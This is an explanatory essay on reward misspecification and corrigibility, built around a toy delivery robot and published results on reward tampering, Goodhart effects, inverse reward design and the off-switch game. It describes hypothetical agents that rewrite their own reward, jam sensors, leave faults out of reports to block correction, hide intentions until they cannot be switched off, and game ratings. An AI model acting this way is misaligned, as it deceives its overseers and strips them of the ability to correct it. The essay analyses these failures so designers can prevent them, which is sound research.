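Those 2.3 million bits take up about 290 kilobytes, less than many phone photos. Supplying them through human ratings would be slow, since a choice between two outcomes gives at most one bit, but a large company could probably collect a few million choices.

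For the delivery robot, the bound is trivial. From a full battery, its 81 policies lead to only nine different runs, and the robot can achieve any of them with certainty. If just one of the nine were acceptable, the simple formula would require less than one bit. The theorem becomes a concern only when nobody can list the outcomes the agent might bring about.

### How the numbers become prohibitive

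The risk is prohibitively large only if safe outcomes are far rarer than one in a hundred or attainability is far lower than one in a million. These two factors don't affect the risk equally.

| Share of outcomes that are safe | Attainability | Least information needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 2.4 megabytes |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |

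Making safe outcomes ten billion times rarer raises the bound only about eightfold, because the bound depends on the logarithm of their share. The bound is proportional to attainability.

For the coding agent, an outcome is the full record of future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of such records, which is more than anyone could supply.

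The terabyte figure needs checking against the paper's own analysis, which counts the bits needed to identify some safe outcome. That number depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and writing out a particular record in full can take far more bits. The first factor alone would reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5 only if no more than about one outcome in 2 to the power of 16 trillion were safe.

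Long records can make safe outcomes extremely rare, though. Suppose a record is safe only if all of its billion independent moments go well, and a random moment has a 99% chance of going well. Identifying a safe record then takes 14.5 million bits. With a threshold of 0.5 and an attainability of one in a million, the bound is about 0.9 terabytes. A designer who could state one rule for judging any moment would need far less information, but the theorem excludes such rules because it treats every outcome's reward as independent.

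### How well the assumptions fit

The least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent. If they were, someone who knew that one run of the robot was safe could infer nothing about a run that differed by a second's delay. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem in which outcomes fall into known clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same reward, and rewards are independent across clusters. The bound has the same form, but p now refers to the attainability of a cluster. In a deterministic environment, this is the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in the cluster.

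They argue that this barely helps, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If either all the outcomes in a cluster are attainable or none are, a cluster is no easier to reach than a single outcome. Suppose instead that each cluster contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million independently of the others. The agent can then reach a given cluster about 63% of the time, and the bound in the simple case falls from 2.3 million bits to less than 4.

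The assumption suits a narrow cluster, such as logs that differ by one character. It is much less convincing for a broad one, such as "the power stays on and nobody is hurt", which an agent could reach by many unrelated routes. The theorem doesn't settle the main question, which is whether broad rules can pick out safe outcomes without leaving exceptions that a capable agent would exploit.

Information about the true reward can also come from sources other than the designer's instructions. A reward model built from a language model draws on a vast amount of text in which people describe what they like and dislike. Whatever the proxy learns about the true reward from that text counts towards the bound.

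Real agents don't optimise perfectly either. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give three reasons why a trained model falls short of its objective: the network can't represent the best policy exactly, training covers only a sample of situations, and the algorithm stops before it finds the best weights. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes how policy gradient training can also stall near a bad output and may never reach the best one, even though the proxy ranks the best one higher. This can happen when the bad output starts out more common than the best one and receives a middling proxy reward.

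Marklund and colleagues note that a model deployed with its parameters frozen isn't explicitly optimising a reward while it works, though it might still behave as if it were. They leave it to future research to establish when such systems are safe. Their result applies to an agent that looks for the outcome with the highest proxy reward, so it can't be read as a forecast for deployed language models.

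Giving the reward a target level doesn't avoid the theorem. The true rewards are already bounded, and the proxy can be any reward that has a highest-ranked outcome, a second-highest and so on, including one that ranks outcomes by how close the battery stays to level 3. A robot that rests beside its charger gets the top score, but so does one that locks the building so that nobody can unplug it. In the model, a fixed rule unrelated to the designer's preferences breaks the tie. A small penalty for every action would favour resting, but the reward would then depend on actions as well as outcomes.

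### Objectives that leave something out

An older result, from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), supports a similar warning without counting bits. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's proxy objective includes only some of them. More of each attribute is always better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.

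They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but their proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, and that revenue and engagement start at 2 and the other two at about 6.8, for a total of about 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the designers would at first see an improvement, because the total rises to 20 when all four are at 5. The total then falls to about 14.1 as diversity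 and well-being reach 0.

The loss is modest here because nothing can fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss can be arbitrarily large. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

One remedy is to make the robot leave unchanged the attributes that the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This can be very restrictive. For example, with diversity and well-being fixed at 6.8, revenue and engagement are already at their best combination, so the system can't improve anything. The other remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes.

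This result doesn't cover homeostatic rewards, because it requires a proxy that always favours more of what it measures. Once the battery is at level 3, the robot gains nothing by diverting resources to it from attributes the reward omits, though the reward still gives the robot no reason to protect those attributes.

A proxy that includes every attribute can also fail. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's criticism that such a proxy can still be simpler than the person's real preferences. They study proxies that trade off the attributes differently than the person would. In their example, the proxy for a restaurant's agent includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some trade-offs, the agent's best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely. In general, if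 no attribute of an outcome can be raised without lowering another, that outcome is the best, or arbitrarily close to the best, under some such proxy, however little people value it.

Cross and colleagues also show that an agent can disagree with people about very little and still prefer a disaster. At a railway junction with four possible switch settings, an agent might agree with people about three and give the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. In a world that varies continuously, a proxy can match people's values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike in value at the worst possible state.

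They concede that such a spike is unnatural, and that they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The specification-complexity theorem is stronger in this respect, because it concerns the average result over the possible preferences and environments and applies to every proxy that contains too little information. But it assumes that rewards are independent, an assumption Cross and colleagues don't need.

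### Optimising less

All these results concern agents that optimise as far as possible. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises its proxy only a little can do good. Let P₀ be a base distribution over policies, in their case an even mixture of the best uninformed ones. The agent picks a new distribution P that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − d(P ‖ P₀)

The second term penalises it for moving away from the base policies, and λ sets the optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies the base probability of each policy by e^(λ × its expected proxy reward), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Developers often apply a similar penalty during training to keep a language model close to its pretrained version.

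Suppose a delivery robot's base policy is to rest on 80% of days, deliver parcels on 19.9%, and spend the remaining 0.1% waving one parcel in front of a scanner all day. The proxy rewards for these days are 0, 1 and 2 respectively, but the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1.

| λ | Days delivering | Days at the scanner | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
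| 1 | 40.1% | 0.5% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 76.9% | 7.8% | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 56.4% | 42.1% | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 6.3% | 93.7% | 1.94 | −0.87 |

Moderate pressure more than triples the true reward, because delivering is common and the scanner trick is rare. Strong pressure makes the trick dominate. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a designer who watched only that column wouldn't know when to stop increasing the pressure.

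The theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, holds no matter how few bits the designer can supply. If the base policies have some chance of differing in true reward, some proxy within that limit, combined with some positive λ, beats the contemporary value. The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. Under slight pressure, the noise cancels out on average, so the true reward rises.

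The theorem is encouraging, but it doesn't give the right λ or the size of the gain, which may be tiny. Real proxies also have systematic errors, like the scanner's, not just random noise.

The penalty can also fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that its effect depends on how quickly extreme proxy rewards become rare under the base policy. Suppose the agent changes its policy so that rewards above some large number t occur with probability 1/t, which raises its average reward by at least 1. If the base probability of such rewards is 1/t², the divergence (using natural logarithms) is about 0.006 at t = 1,000 and 0.00001 at t = 1,000,000. The agent can therefore keep the gain while shrinking the penalty toward zero by aiming for more extreme rewards. If the base probability is instead e^(−t), the divergence stays close to 1 as t grows.

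Rewards of the first kind are called heavy-tailed. When errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies earn unlimited proxy reward while doing no more good than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for language and found no clear sign of heavy tails, though they warn that future reward models might have them. They also note that a bounded reward prevents this failure. A target level does help here, because a homeostatic reward of −D can never exceed 0.

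Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which limits the influence of rare, extreme rewards. For a broad class of reward distributions, this keeps the proxy reward bounded as long as the policy stays within a fixed distance of the base. But bounding the proxy reward doesn't by itself raise the true reward.

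Cross and colleagues favour designs such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of the base actions instead of taking the best. If the delivery robot picked from the top 10% of its days, it would deliver 99% of the time and use the scanner trick 1% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.98. If it picked from the top 0.1%, it would use the trick every day. The fraction therefore matters as much as λ did, and is just as hard to choose without knowing how common the bad policies are.

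Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the breaking point is near or where to set the limit. The delivery robot's designer can look for the breaking point by raising optimisation pressure in small steps and counting the parcels that actually arrive. That helps only if she can still stop the robot or change its reward when the count begins to fall.

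## Arranging for the reward to be changed

A designer who can't foresee every outcome needs a way to correct the reward after the robot has started work. A setpoint that was right in spring may be wrong by autumn because the battery has aged or the office has moved. This need conflicts with another requirement, that the robot leave its own reward alone.

### Scoring a change of setpoint

The robot starts at level 1 with a setpoint of 3 and is rewarded for the fall in drive. Suppose it also has an action that rewrites the setpoint without changing the battery level. If the program calculates each drive from the setpoint in force at the time, changing the setpoint to 1 takes the drive from 2 to 0 and earns 2.0 at once. Charging twice earns only 1.9, as before. The best policy is therefore to rewrite the setpoint and then rest, leaving the battery nearly empty.

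The gap is small because the two options differ only in the delay of the second charge. A slow charger widens the gap. If each level takes two steps to charge, charging is worth 1.63.

If the designer tries to remove the gain by using a single setpoint for both battery levels in each step, the rewriting step itself earns 0, but the problem gets worse. The robot can charge from 1 to 3, change the setpoint to 1, deliver twice, change the setpoint back to 3 and start again. Two steps in every three then earn a point, for a return of 7.01.

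A better remedy is for the robot to evaluate every future using its current setpoint. Rewriting the setpoint to 1 then earns 0, because the robot would stay at level 1, which is no improvement by its current setpoint. Charging still earns 1.9, so the robot does not rewrite the setpoint.

But suppose a fault makes the battery overheat above level 2. The robot is at level 3, and the designer wants to lower the setpoint to 2. After the change, the robot would deliver one parcel and rest at level 2. Under its present setpoint, that is worth −1, while carrying on as before is worth 0. As with the earlier change of setpoint from 3 to 1, the robot has a reason to prevent the correction, here whenever doing so would lose it less than 1 point. If the robot writes its own fault reports, it could do this by leaving out the fault.

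So the rule that stops the robot from cheating also gives it a reason to resist repair.

### The argument that agents preserve their goals

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification, and the delivery robot's resistance is a small example. A system that predicts the results of its actions will expect a version of itself with a different goal to bring about less of what it now values. The argument doesn't assume a survival instinct or an attachment to staying the same, and the robot resists only because it expects to lose 1 point.

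*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist turns into a book burner. It also lists three exceptions. A system might have a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that values having the number zero stored in its place. It might delete parts of a very large utility function to save memory. Or it might add a taste for revenge and show this to its rivals so that they believe its threats.

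Omohundro also discusses wireheading, which is named after rats that had wires in their brains' pleasure centres and pressed a button for stimulation instead of eating. If a chess robot keeps a count of its wins in memory and its goal is to make that count large, it can raise the count directly instead of playing. He says the problem doesn't arise if the robot's goal is to win games in the world.

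Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, concluded instead that wireheading remains unsolved for self-improving optimisers above a certain level of ability. He has a point, because a program can only learn about games in the world through something stored in memory. Telling the delivery robot to care about its real charge doesn't help unless the designer can specify how the program should work out that charge from the gauge.

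Both concern a system that compares possible futures before it acts. A trained network that only maps battery levels to actions doesn't do this, but it could learn to rewrite its setpoint if it tried doing so during training, as with the scanner trick. It is less likely to learn to resist a correction that never occurred during training.

### Planning with the current reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) worked out which designs give an agent a reason to interfere with its reward. They use "tampering" more narrowly than "reward hacking". An agent tampers when it changes the reward function, the feedback that trains that function or the information that reaches it, but not when it only games a badly written reward function.

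Their method uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. If there is no such path, the agent has no incentive to tamper with it, however capable the agent is. If there is a path, the agent may have an incentive, but the diagram can't prove that it does.

Their running example is a small grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The user wants diamonds there, but the agent's initial reward pays for rocks by mistake. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the reward. The agent can also step on two tiles that change what it earns for rocks and for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues reasoned out what an optimal agent of each design would do:

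- A standard agent, which maximises whatever reward it receives, sets both payments to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- An agent that judges the future by its current reward, and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that judges the future by its current reward, but plans as if it would go on following that reward whatever happens, doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user. After the correction it collects diamonds.

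They trace the idea of judging by the current reward to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs. The idea of ignoring one's own future change of behaviour comes from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on agents that people can safely interrupt. The next table applies the three designs to the delivery robot. Each cell gives the robot's estimate of its return from the two options. The robot loses no reward by preventing the correction.

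| How the robot scores a plan | At level 1: rewrite setpoint to 1 / charge | At level 3: accept setpoint 2 / prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| By whichever setpoint is in force | 2.0 / 1.9 | 0 / 0 |
| By the present setpoint, foreseeing its changed behaviour | 0 / 1.9 | −1 / 0 |
| By the present setpoint, as if its behaviour won't change | 1.71 / 1.9 | 0 / 0 |

In the bottom row, the robot expects to keep charging to level 3 even after rewriting its setpoint, so it sees rewriting as a wasted step. It also expects to keep resting at level 3 after the designer corrects the setpoint, so it sees no loss in the correction. Both expectations are wrong, but they make the robot safe because they lead it to leave its own setpoint alone and let the designer change it.

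A designer may get one of these designs without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may ignore future changes of behaviour, while some variants of a related algorithm, SARSA, may take them into account. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as if the agent will next take the action that looks best. SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, so a later change in behaviour can affect its estimates.

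The bottom row depends on two assumptions. The first is that the setpoint has no direct effect on the world. If a display on the robot's lid showed the setpoint, and people hurried to plug in robots with high setpoints, the robot would have a reason to raise its own. Omohundro's agent that advertises its taste for revenge breaks the same assumption. The second is that the reward depends only on the state of the world, not on what the reward function will be later.

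Indifference also has a drawback, because an indifferent robot has no reason to protect its setpoint from accidental changes. If a technician typed 0 by mistake, a robot at level 3 would deliver three parcels and run out of charge. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether protection from accidents or openness to correction matters more. Most designers should choose openness, because a password can also protect the setpoint from accidents.

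### Tampering with the readings

Nothing so far stops the robot from interfering with its battery gauge. If it can jam the gauge at 3 while the battery is at level 1, the measured drive falls from 2 to 0, which earns 2.0 without any change to the setpoint. Everitt and colleagues give the similar example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

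One solution is to make the reward depend on everything the agent has done and observed. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, the designer can give reward only while the agent follows that sequence, so an agent that jammed the gauge would stop receiving reward. However, a designer who could write this reward could usually write the policy instead.

Bill Hibbard's more practical proposal bases the reward on the agent's estimate of the state of the world. A robot that plans its deliveries needs a good estimate of its charge. That estimate can account for the robot having jammed the gauge, so the jammed reading wouldn't raise the reward.

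However, the reward function has to interpret the estimate correctly. The pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1) might mean that the battery is probably full in one version of the agent's model, but probably empty after further training. A reward function that still used the old interpretation would then encourage the opposite of the intended behaviour. The designer has to recheck the interpretation whenever the model changes, and for a large neural network this may be harder than guarding the gauge.

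### Fixed goals and chosen goals

A designer could avoid some of these problems by hardwiring the reward, so that neither the robot nor anyone else can change it. The main advantage is that the robot's behavior becomes easier to predict. Every calculation about the delivery robot assumes a known reward, and the designer can learn more about next year's robot from testing this year's if both have the same reward.

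A hardwired reward can't adjust to changes such as a damaged battery, and in a complex environment it may require more information than anyone can supply in advance. Hardwiring is also difficult to enforce on a capable system. Omohundro expects such a system to treat a barrier to self-modification as one more problem to solve, perhaps by building another agent to do what it can't do itself. Everitt and colleagues likewise don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely as agents improve, so they prefer to remove the agent's incentive to tamper with its reward.

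At the other extreme, an agent could choose its own goals. Gershman (2025) argues in *Subjective functions* that this ability is an important part of human intelligence. He cites an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds had to fetch a pencil from a wall. Most took one within easy reach when simply told to get a pencil, but when invited to play, they tended to go for pencils they had to jump for. Nobody gave them the goal of jumping, but once they had it, they pursued it efficiently.

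In his proposal, the agent picks a goal state, receives a reward of 1 for being there and learns a policy for that goal. It chooses between goals by expected prediction error, which works out as

U = V − V̂

Here V is the return the agent would get from pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that return. A goal scores highly when the agent underestimates its return. A goal the agent has mastered scores 0 because the estimate is already right, and so does an impossible goal that it correctly rates as worthless.

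Gershman also gives a mixed version, V − (1 − α)V̂, where α is a weight between 0 and 1. The table shows how the choice depends on α for invented values. The last row is for an agent that declares every state rewarding, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.9.

| Goal | V | V̂ | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar delivery route | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A new route, harder than it looks worth | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
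| Everything is rewarding | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Gershman argues that the proposal is hard to game by self-deception, and the table supports this at α = 0 once the agent's estimates have caught up. At α = 0.5, however, an agent free to choose such a reward would choose bliss. This is consistent with Gershman's remark that people may differ in α, and so in how prone they are to self-deception. Restricting the choice to single goal states would rule out the last row, but the designer would then have hardwired part of the reward after all.

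He presents no experiments and says the framework isn't yet a practical algorithm. An agent would also need some idea of how wrong its estimates are before it could use them to choose goals. The proposal suits research on open-ended learning better than it suits the delivery robot. At α = 0, a robot that had learned its rounds perfectly would stop doing them, because nothing in the rule for choosing goals refers to what the designer wants.

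People can change their own rewards as well as choose their goals. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of an alcoholic who takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. The person acts on their present goals to change a reward that would have led them away from those goals. Most of us would approve, but if an agent did the same to the reward function its programmer wrote, she would find it much harder to predict what the agent would end up pursuing.

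### The written reward as evidence

A third possibility, between a fixed reward and a freely chosen one, is that the goal stays fixed but the agent doesn't know exactly what it is. The goal is whatever the designer wants, and the reward she writes is evidence about it. If she later rewrites the reward, the change is more evidence, so the agent has a reason to look at it.

Inverse reward design, the cautious method mentioned in the discussion of tuning, is one way to do this. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Alice designs a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava because there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive through any lava in its way. But a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so a robot using inverse reward design can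 infer that she might have meant that one.

The inference assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. For each goal w that she might have, the robot calculates

P(w given the written reward) ∝ P(w) × e^(β × score) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability, or how likely the goal seemed before she wrote anything. The score is how well the behaviour produced by the written reward would do in training if w were her goal. β is how good the robot thinks she is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, so a goal gains no advantage if all those rewards score highly under it.

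This also applies to the damaged battery. Suppose the robot considers two goals equally likely: "keep the level at 3" and "keep it at 3, but never use overheating cells". Its battery was healthy in training, so its behaviour there scored the same under both goals, and each keeps a probability of 50%. Suppose also that once the fault appears, staying at level 3 scores 0 under the plain goal and −10 under the careful one, while moving to level 2 scores −1 and 0 respectively. Staying then averages −5 and moving averages −0.5, so the robot lowers its charge before anybody has told it to.

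It would do so if the careful goal had a probability above 1 in 11. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use cautious planning, which gives more weight to the worst possibilities and would lower that threshold. They report that their agents did much better than literal ones in simulated worlds with lava, even when the designer hadn't built a lava detector.

The method takes a lot of computation, because calculating Z means working out how an agent would behave under many rewards that nobody wrote. More computing power won't help if the robot gives the careful goal a prior probability of 0. The robot will then never consider that goal, and caution about the remaining goals won't protect the battery. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, makes few assumptions about what the possible goals look like, but it still needs a prior over them.

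### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the same idea to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot tries to maximise the person's utility but is unsure what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the plan or switch the robot off.

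Suppose the delivery robot is considering a short cut through a meeting room. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the short cut helps, which is worth 10 to the designer, and a 40% chance that it disrupts a meeting, which is worth −10. The designer knows which would happen.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the short cut only when it helps.

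So the robot waits, and it has no reason to disable the switch. Being switched off isn't a loss to it, because she would switch it off only if the short cut were harmful. This robot learns something about its goal when she presses the button, whereas the earlier robots' loss from being switched off depended on how the program recorded an empty battery.

The result holds for any beliefs if the person never makes mistakes. Real people do make mistakes, and the table shows what happens if she makes the wrong decision 20% of the time.

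| Robot's confidence that the short cut helps | Act at once | Wait, no mistakes | Wait, 20% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, as they are here, a robot that leans towards acting should wait if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. At 60% confidence, it waits if her error rate is no more than 40%. At 99%, it bypasses her if she errs more than once in a hundred decisions.

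A robot is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. In their calculations, where the person errs mostly when little is at stake, the robot defers more when it is uncertain about what is good for her, and less when her choices have little to do with what is good for her.

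The robot compares her error rate with its own confidence, which may be misplaced. Suppose the short cut really helps only 60% of the time, but a bad prior has made the robot 99% sure that it helps. The robot bypasses her and gets 2 on average. If it had waited for her, it would have averaged 4, even if she erred 20% of the time. So the benefit disappears when the robot is badly wrong about what she wants, which is when she most needs the switch. The paper warns that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct.

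Making the robot permanently unsure doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that knows too little about what people want can't pick a useful plan to propose. The calculations show that this loss grows with the number of available plans. The robot should be as uncertain as the evidence warrants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the model so that the action's value is drawn at random and the robot has its own subjective belief about it, which makes it easier to see that the belief and the value can differ.

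Everitt and colleagues explain that such errors are hard to repair by further learning because the agent never observes the true reward, so it can't check its assumptions about how people's instructions relate to their wishes. The designer has to supply those assumptions, and if they are wrong, the agent may dismiss a sound correction as uninformative. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges a further limitation of its model, in which the button is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what it needs in some other way, it might disable the switch first, find out, and then decide for itself.

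### Rewards that users adjust

Many designers will change the reward as they go, in response to what users report, rather than build an explicit model of their own wishes. David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a version of this in their 2025 chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which Byrnes quotes at length. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable things such as profit, exam results or heart rate. A neural network would combine these measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Users would say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination in response.

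This gives the system two levels. The agent maximises the combined measurements, and the user's satisfaction determines how the network combines them. For the delivery robot, the measurements might be parcels delivered, battery level and complaints. If the user kept finding the robot in the corridor with a flat battery, their dissatisfaction would lead the network to give battery level more weight.

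Silver and Sutton see safety benefits in this. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that they think agents embedded in the real world could learn to recognise unintended consequences and adjust. In a podcast that Byrnes also quotes, Silver says a system that began to make too many paperclips would notice people's distress and choose a different combination. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that much research remains to be done.

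Byrnes thinks the plan fails at both levels. A very capable agent with the fitness reward could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If the reward includes human feedback, the agent could force people to give good feedback, or change the people so that they do. Choosing the combination more carefully doesn't help if every available combination rewards something dangerous.

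He accepts that the usual cycle of training an agent, seeing what goes wrong and editing the reward works today and will keep working for some time. But he thinks it will stop working once an agent can foresee the edit and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions until nobody can switch it off. The robot that left the fault out of its report behaved in the same way, though it was far less capable than such an agent would be.

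Byrnes's examples show that particular rewards fail. To support the claim that all rewards fail, he mainly offers to explain how an agent could game any reward that someone writes down. He grants that a reward covering only the next hour would reduce the danger, but objects that it would give up the long-term planning that makes such agents attractive. A delivery robot doesn't need long-term planning, so this is a good trade-off for its designer. The argument applies to agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, and Byrnes treats language models trained on human text as a different case.

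A commenter on Byrnes's post asked what would happen if an agent's situation changed faster than people could edit its reward. Byrnes replied that people might give an AI human-like social drives and accept whatever values it developed, much as each generation entrusts the future to the next. The commenter objected that later generations have so far been able to repair earlier ones' mistakes, and that AI could end this. The same objection applies to any plan for correcting rewards, because such a plan is useful only while mistakes can still be reversed.

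An agent can influence the people who update it without using force. Suppose a robot delivers parcels to ten offices, but only one office rates it. If the robot serves all ten equally, that office gives it 0.7 out of 1. If it always serves that office first, the rating rises to 0.95, and the other nine wait longer. No one has tampered with anything, but the higher rating reflects only the better service that one office receives.

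Everitt and colleagues describe a way to remove the incentive. The agent predicts how people would have updated the reward if it had followed some harmless fixed policy, such as waiting by the charger, and maximises that predicted reward. The robot then gains nothing by hiding the battery fault, because if it had waited by the charger, the designer would have found the fault and lowered the setpoint.

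With this method, if the robot scratches the walls while delivering and the designer adds a penalty for scratches, the robot may ignore the penalty because she would never have added it for a robot that sat still. The suggested remedy is a combined approach in which people can switch off the whole prediction scheme, but the agent plans as if they never will.

### What to settle before the robot starts work

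The designer should first decide who may change the reward. For the delivery robot, she could give this power to herself and one technician, using a key that the robot can't operate. The ten offices that receive parcels shouldn't have the key, since each would gain from a reward that favoured it. They can still send complaints, and she should collect these from all of them.

She should also decide in advance what evidence justifies a change, and that evidence shouldn't come through the robot. The recipients can count the parcels, and the technician can test the battery with a separate instrument. A written rule, such as "lower the setpoint to 2 if the cells overheat above level 2", protects her from a robot that leaves things out of its reports and from the temptation to keep adjusting the reward until the numbers look good.

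If the robot learns by adding up all the rewards that follow a change of setpoint, it learns that some setpoints bring more reward than others. She can avoid this by ending the sum at the moment of the change and filling in the rest with the return predicted under the old setpoint. At level 1, rewriting the setpoint is then worth 1.71, less than the 1.9 for charging. At level 3, her correction doesn't lower the robot's return, as the bottom row of the table of three designs shows.

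She can test this before relying on it. She puts the maintenance console on the robot's shortest route, leaves a second route that is one step longer, and has the technician stand at the console on only some days. If the robot takes the longer route only when the technician is there, it has learned to avoid being corrected.
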